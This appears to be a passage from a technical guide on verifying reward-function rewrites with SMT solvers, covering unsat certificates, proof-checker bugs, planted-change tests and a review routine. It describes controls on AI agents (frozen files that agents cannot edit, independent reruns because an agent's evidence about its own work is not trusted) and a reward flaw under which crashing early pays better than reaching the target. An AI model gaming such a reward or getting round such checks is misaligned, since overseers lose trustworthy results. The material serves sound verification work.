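A solver can supply a certificate with `unsat`, which is a list of small steps that end in a contradiction. Checking the steps is much simpler than finding them, so a small program can do it. Philipp illustrates this with four statements about two truth values, x and y:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate shows in two steps that no choice of x and y makes all four lines true. Step 5 is the claim that x is true, with lines 1 and 2 cited as support. If x were false, y would have to be true for line 1 to hold, but that would make line 2 false. Step 6 is the contradiction, with step 5 and lines 3 and 4 cited as support. Since x is true, y must be true for line 3 to hold, but that makes line 4 false. The checker can follow these citations without searching.

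For linear arithmetic, a step can list one multiplier for each inequality. For example, suppose the inequalities are x + y ≥ 3, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1. If each multiplier is 1, adding the last two gives x + y ≤ 2, which contradicts the first. This kind of step suits reward functions like the running example, whose formulas consist mostly of linear inequalities.

cvc5's support for certificates is more developed than Z3's. According to *Challenging Benchmarks for Diagrammatic Equivalence of Circuits in TPTP and SMT-LIB* (2026), cvc5 can write proofs in the LFSC, Eunoia and Alethe formats. The researchers also tested Z3 but did not choose it for producing proofs. *Lean-SMT* (2025) presents a program that replays cvc5's proofs in the proof assistant Lean. Lean's kernel accepted 15,271 of 21,595 proofs (71%). Ethos is a separate checker written in C++, and its users also have to trust the list of proof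 rules it reads.

*crush* (2026) describes a way to use Lean without a full certificate, by searching for a new proof from only the assertions in the unsat core.

Philipp had AI agents extend Z3 to write certificates, and had them build verified checkers for those certificates. The checkers certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages, in about the same time as the original verification. Three of those packages were the checkers and the rest were small examples, so the result doesn't predict coverage for other code. The certificate format also doesn't support strings or the theory of arrays, which rules out many answer graders.

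Certificates for `unsat` answers are not yet routine. Under its 2026 rules, the solvers' annual contest has a track that validates the solutions behind `sat` answers, but none that requires checkable proofs of `unsat` (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*).

A certificate can also fail to support the claim. Philipp found that drat-trim, an established proof checker, accepted a false proof because it read the number −010 as −8. Scripts often add temporary assertions for one query and remove them before the next, but Sundance, a new solver, ignored the removal commands. It could then return `unsat` because of an assertion that no longer applied, along with a valid proof for the problem that still included that assertion.

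Donaldson points out that no proof checker can catch a mistake in the specification. In a reward comparison, the specification includes the two formulas and the precondition. If an engineer translated `speed > 10` as `speed > 100` in both versions, a valid certificate would confirm a result about the wrong functions.

### Testing the check with planted changes

Comparing the original with an identical copy tests a setup for false alarms. To test it for false proofs, an engineer can plant known changes in the rewrite and confirm that the check detects each of them. For the corrected rewrite, with distance and speed at least 0, the results should be:

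| Planted change | Result | Example input | Original | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `speed > 10` becomes `speed < 10` | sat | `dist` = 0, `speed` = 0, no collision | 50 | 70 |
| the speed term is missing | sat | `dist` = 0, `speed` = 11, no collision | 48 | 50 |
| −100 becomes −10 | sat | `dist` = 0, `speed` = 0, collision | −50 | 40 |
| `speed > 10` becomes `speed >= 10` | unsat | none | | |

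The last change has no effect, because the penalty at a speed of 10 is 2 × 0 = 0. Before planting a change, the engineer should therefore find an input on which it alters the reward and run both functions on that input to confirm the difference. *Certify What You Plant* (2026), which tests certificates for logic problems, also distinguishes planted errors that make a certificate invalid from those that don't. Its checker, which shares no code with the program that generates the problems, caught every error that made a certificate invalid.

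Which changes the check misses can help to locate the fault. If the solver returns `unsat` for every change, the precondition may be contradictory, or the script may be comparing the original with itself. If it misses only the change to the collision penalty, the precondition probably excludes collisions. The changes belong in the source file rather than the formula, so that they also test the translation.

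In Philipp's project, a reviewer planted 18 changes in the program that reads floating-point and bit-vector queries, and 15 of them passed the existing tests. Three of the 15 could have led to false proofs, including one that swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The project needed 101 new tests to catch all 18.

The final message needs testing too. Swapping two exit commands in one of Philipp's checkers made it print "verified" for every proof it rejected, and the altered program still passed formal verification. A script for reward functions might print "equivalence proved" whenever the solver doesn't return `sat`, even if it returns `unknown`. Running the script on a query that always times out would expose this mistake.

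Planted changes tend to be simple, so a check that catches them all may still miss a subtle mistake. Testing the check on bugs from the project's own history also helps. Lopes and colleagues similarly tested Alive2 on 36 bugs that other people had reported.

### A procedure for changing reward code

A team can turn these checks into a routine:

1. Freeze the original by storing a copy that the author of the rewrite can't edit.
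2. Move the reward logic of both versions into pure cores.
3. On every edit, test the precondition, run the planted changes, and then compare the versions.
4. Record the answers to the six questions beside the result.
5. Send each counterexample to the person who owns the objective, meaning whoever decides what the agent should aim for.

Philipp's project enforces the first step with a program that blocks edits to frozen files. An agent that finds a frozen specification unworkable can report the problem but can't change the file. Evidence that an agent produces about its own work doesn't count, so a separate agent then reruns every check from a clean state. Even these reruns need scrutiny, since one comparison compared no files because the file names were wrong.

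For the fourth step, Philipp uses a manifest that lists every unproved assumption with a reason. A tool compares the manifest with the code and fails if they differ. A reward project could do the same with preconditions and stubs, so that nobody can add an assumption unnoticed.

A check that runs on every edit will sometimes time out without an answer. Donaldson explains that renaming a variable or reordering assertions can make a successful proof fail, especially for formulas with "for all" or "there exists". Engineers at Amazon Web Services have seen verified code stop verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits. Donaldson suggests that an AI agent could adjust the solver's options and the encoding until the proof works again. For reward code, that agent shouldn't be able to edit the precondition or either function, and any new encoding has to pass the test with the planted changes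 again.

The fifth step matters because a counterexample can raise a question about the goal. The faulty rewrite gives −100 for a collision at the target, while the original gives −50. An engineer can confirm the difference, but the owner has to decide whether reaching the target should still earn a bonus after a crash. If it should, the rewrite needs fixing. Otherwise the original is wrong, and correcting it is a deliberate change that should be a separate edit.

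When a refactoring and a deliberate change have to go in together, a formula can separate the intended difference from unintended ones. Suppose the owner wants to raise the collision penalty from 100 to 200. With `original` and `compare` from the earlier Z3 example, and `rewrite` as the new version's formula, the query is:

```python
intended = If(collided, original - 100, original)
compare(intended, rewrite)
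```

If this returns `unsat`, the larger penalty is the only change for inputs that satisfy the precondition. Any counterexample is an unintended difference.

### Faithful copies of a flawed reward

A proof of equivalence doesn't show that the original was correct. Philipp notes that freezing a specification protects it from edits but doesn't make it correct, and the same is true of freezing a reward function.

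The running example has a flaw that the corrected rewrite preserves. Without discounting, a vehicle that starts 200 units from the target and drives at 10, the highest speed without a penalty, gets −190, −180 and so on to −10, then 50 on arrival, for a total of −1,850. If it crashes on the first step without getting any closer, it gets −100 − 200 = −300. So if a collision ends the episode, crashing immediately earns a much higher total reward than driving to the target at that speed.

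When a collision doesn't end the episode, the vehicle still has to make the trip, so crashing only lowers its total reward. Editing the simulator so that collisions end the episode could therefore teach the agent to crash, even if the reward function is unchanged.

Changing the learning algorithm's settings can also change behaviour. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later reward is worth about 1.81 now, so the agent waits. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth about 0.70, so the agent takes the immediate reward. Comparing the old and new reward code would not detect this change in settings.
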